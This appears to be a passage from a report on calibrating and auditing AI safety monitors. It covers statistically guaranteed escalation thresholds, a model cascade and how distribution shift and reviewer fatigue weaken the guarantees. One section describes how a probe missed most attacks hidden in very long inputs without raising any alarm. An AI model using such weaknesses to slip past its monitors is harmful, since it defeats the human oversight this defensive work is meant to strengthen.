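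The right percentage of cases to audit varies by company. One that changes its models or tools every few weeks needs more audits than one that rarely does, because each change can make earlier results out of date.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Once a company has labelled cases, it still has to allow for luck when it picks a threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a way to do this that works with any trained model:

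1. The company sets a limit on the error rate and an acceptable chance of breaking it, then lists some candidate thresholds.
2. It counts each candidate's errors on labelled cases that it didn't use for training. From these it calculates a p-value, the chance of so few errors if the true rate were exactly at the limit.
3. It keeps the candidates with low enough p-values, after allowing for the number of tests.

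Suppose the firm wants its first checker to miss at most 10% of harmful actions, and accepts a 10% chance of exceeding that limit. The firm tests four thresholds on 200 harmful actions. A threshold with a true miss rate of 10% would miss 20 of them on average.

| Escalate above | Misses out of 200 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4 | Below 0.01% |
| 1% | 9 | 0.4% |
| 2% | 13 | 5.7% |
| 4% | 17 | 29% |

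The simplest way to allow for four tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 10% by four. Only the two lowest thresholds have p-values below 2.5%, so the firm would keep those. Fixed-sequence testing keeps the 2% threshold as well. The firm decides the order beforehand, starts with the most cautious threshold, and compares each p-value with the full 10% until one exceeds it. There is then at least a 90% chance that every threshold it keeps is within the limit, so the firm can use the one that escalates the fewest cases.

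With only 50 harmful actions to test on, a threshold would pass only if it missed at most one of them.

Pona and colleagues used this method to keep expert calls within a budget. Their system can instead guarantee a level of accuracy, but then there may be no threshold that qualifies.

### A cascade with guaranteed agreement

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) applied a similar test to a whole cascade. Each model compared two AI-written texts and predicted which one people would prefer. Mistral-7B, a small model, judged first and passed low-confidence cases to GPT-3.5, which passed its own to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence was also low, the system gave no verdict.

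Jung and colleagues set each model's threshold by fixed-sequence testing on the cases that the models below it had escalated. They divided the acceptable 10% chance of failure equally among the three models, so that the guarantee covered the whole cascade. To measure confidence, they showed a model examples of human preferences, asked it to predict the next choice, and repeated this with different examples. They treated disagreement among the predictions as low confidence. For GPT-4, this method roughly halved the calibration error.

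They used 500 labelled cases to set the thresholds and repeated each experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Method | Summaries: runs that met a 90% target | Summaries: cases decided | Chat: runs that met an 85% target | Chat: cases decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade with tested thresholds | 90.8% | 55.7% | 91.0% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4, lowest threshold that met the target on the labelled cases | 47.5% | 57.7% | 54.4% | 60.9% |
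| GPT-4, confidence taken at face value | 42.0% | 89.6% | 0.1% | 95.2% |

The middle row suggests that a company that tunes a threshold until it just meets a target on test data will probably miss that target on new cases about half the time.

The guarantee did not require the strongest model. On the chat data, GPT-4 agreed with people 77.8% of the time when it judged every case. A cascade of three weaker models decided 68.3% of cases and agreed with people on 80.3% of those, at about an eighth of the cost. But more elaborate confidence estimates can cancel the savings. The chat cascade in the table queried each model five times and cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case.

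People also disagreed more often about cases where the system gave no verdict. A company that sends such cases to a reviewer should therefore not assume one person's answer is correct.

### What the guarantees assume

These guarantees hold only if the labelled cases are a random sample of future cases and the labels are right. Reviewers' past verdicts don't come from a random sample. The firm could sample all its traffic at random, but at 50 cases a day, collecting 200 harmful actions would take 11 years. Past incidents and deliberate tests are quicker to collect, but future harm may not resemble either.

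The company also has to limit the share of harmful cases that its checkers miss. A guarantee of 99% agreement isn't enough, because at the invented firm even a checker that cleared everything would meet it.

Thresholds may work nearly as well when the cases change slightly. Jung and colleagues set their thresholds on texts from one group of AI models and tested them on texts from another. The cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, though it decided somewhat fewer cases.

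### When the cases change

A larger change can make a guarantee meaningless. The standard probe from Kramár and colleagues missed 88% of attacks in very long texts but only 10% in short ones. Certifying a threshold on short requests would not have revealed the problem. The probe also raised no false alarms on long harmless requests, so the failure would not have added to the next tier's workload.

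Other designs failed more obviously, by flagging too many harmless texts. One probe caught every attack in the long texts but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

Kramár and colleagues tested two remedies. Training the standard probe on long texts cut its miss rate on them to 1.3%, with a false alarm rate of 1.2%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The redesigned probe, which needed only short texts for training, did almost as well, with about the same rate of false alarms.

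Neither remedy helps until someone notices that the cases have changed. A company can detect changes without reviewers' verdicts by recording the length of each case and the tools involved, then comparing these with the cases it used to set its thresholds. It can then audit unfamiliar kinds of cases more heavily.

### When the reviewers change

The labels can also become less reliable even when the cases stay the same. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy scans correctly cleared fell from 83% early in the morning to 72% late in the morning. They also found that nine people in an image-labelling project passed its attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session.

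If the invented firm's reviewers changed as those radiologists did, they would wrongly call about 28 of their 100 harmless cases harmful instead of 17. If they still recognized 80% of real harm, the share of escalated cases recorded as harmful would rise from 45% to 51%, and the checkers would seem to have improved even though only the reviewers had changed.

Mou and colleagues' remedy is to defer less to people whose accuracy is falling. With a simulated radiologist, this raised the average AUROC on chest X-rays from 0.79 to 0.84. On hate speech, it raised accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 points. The most realistic test replayed the actual answers of three image annotators, and accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest of these gains could be due to chance.

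When a tired reviewer overlooks a harmful action, they record a clean audit, so the checkers seem to miss fewer harmful actions than they do. Better routing doesn't correct this error, but the firm can estimate it by planting known harmful cases among the audits. If reviewers find only half of them, the firm should double its estimate of what the checkers missed.
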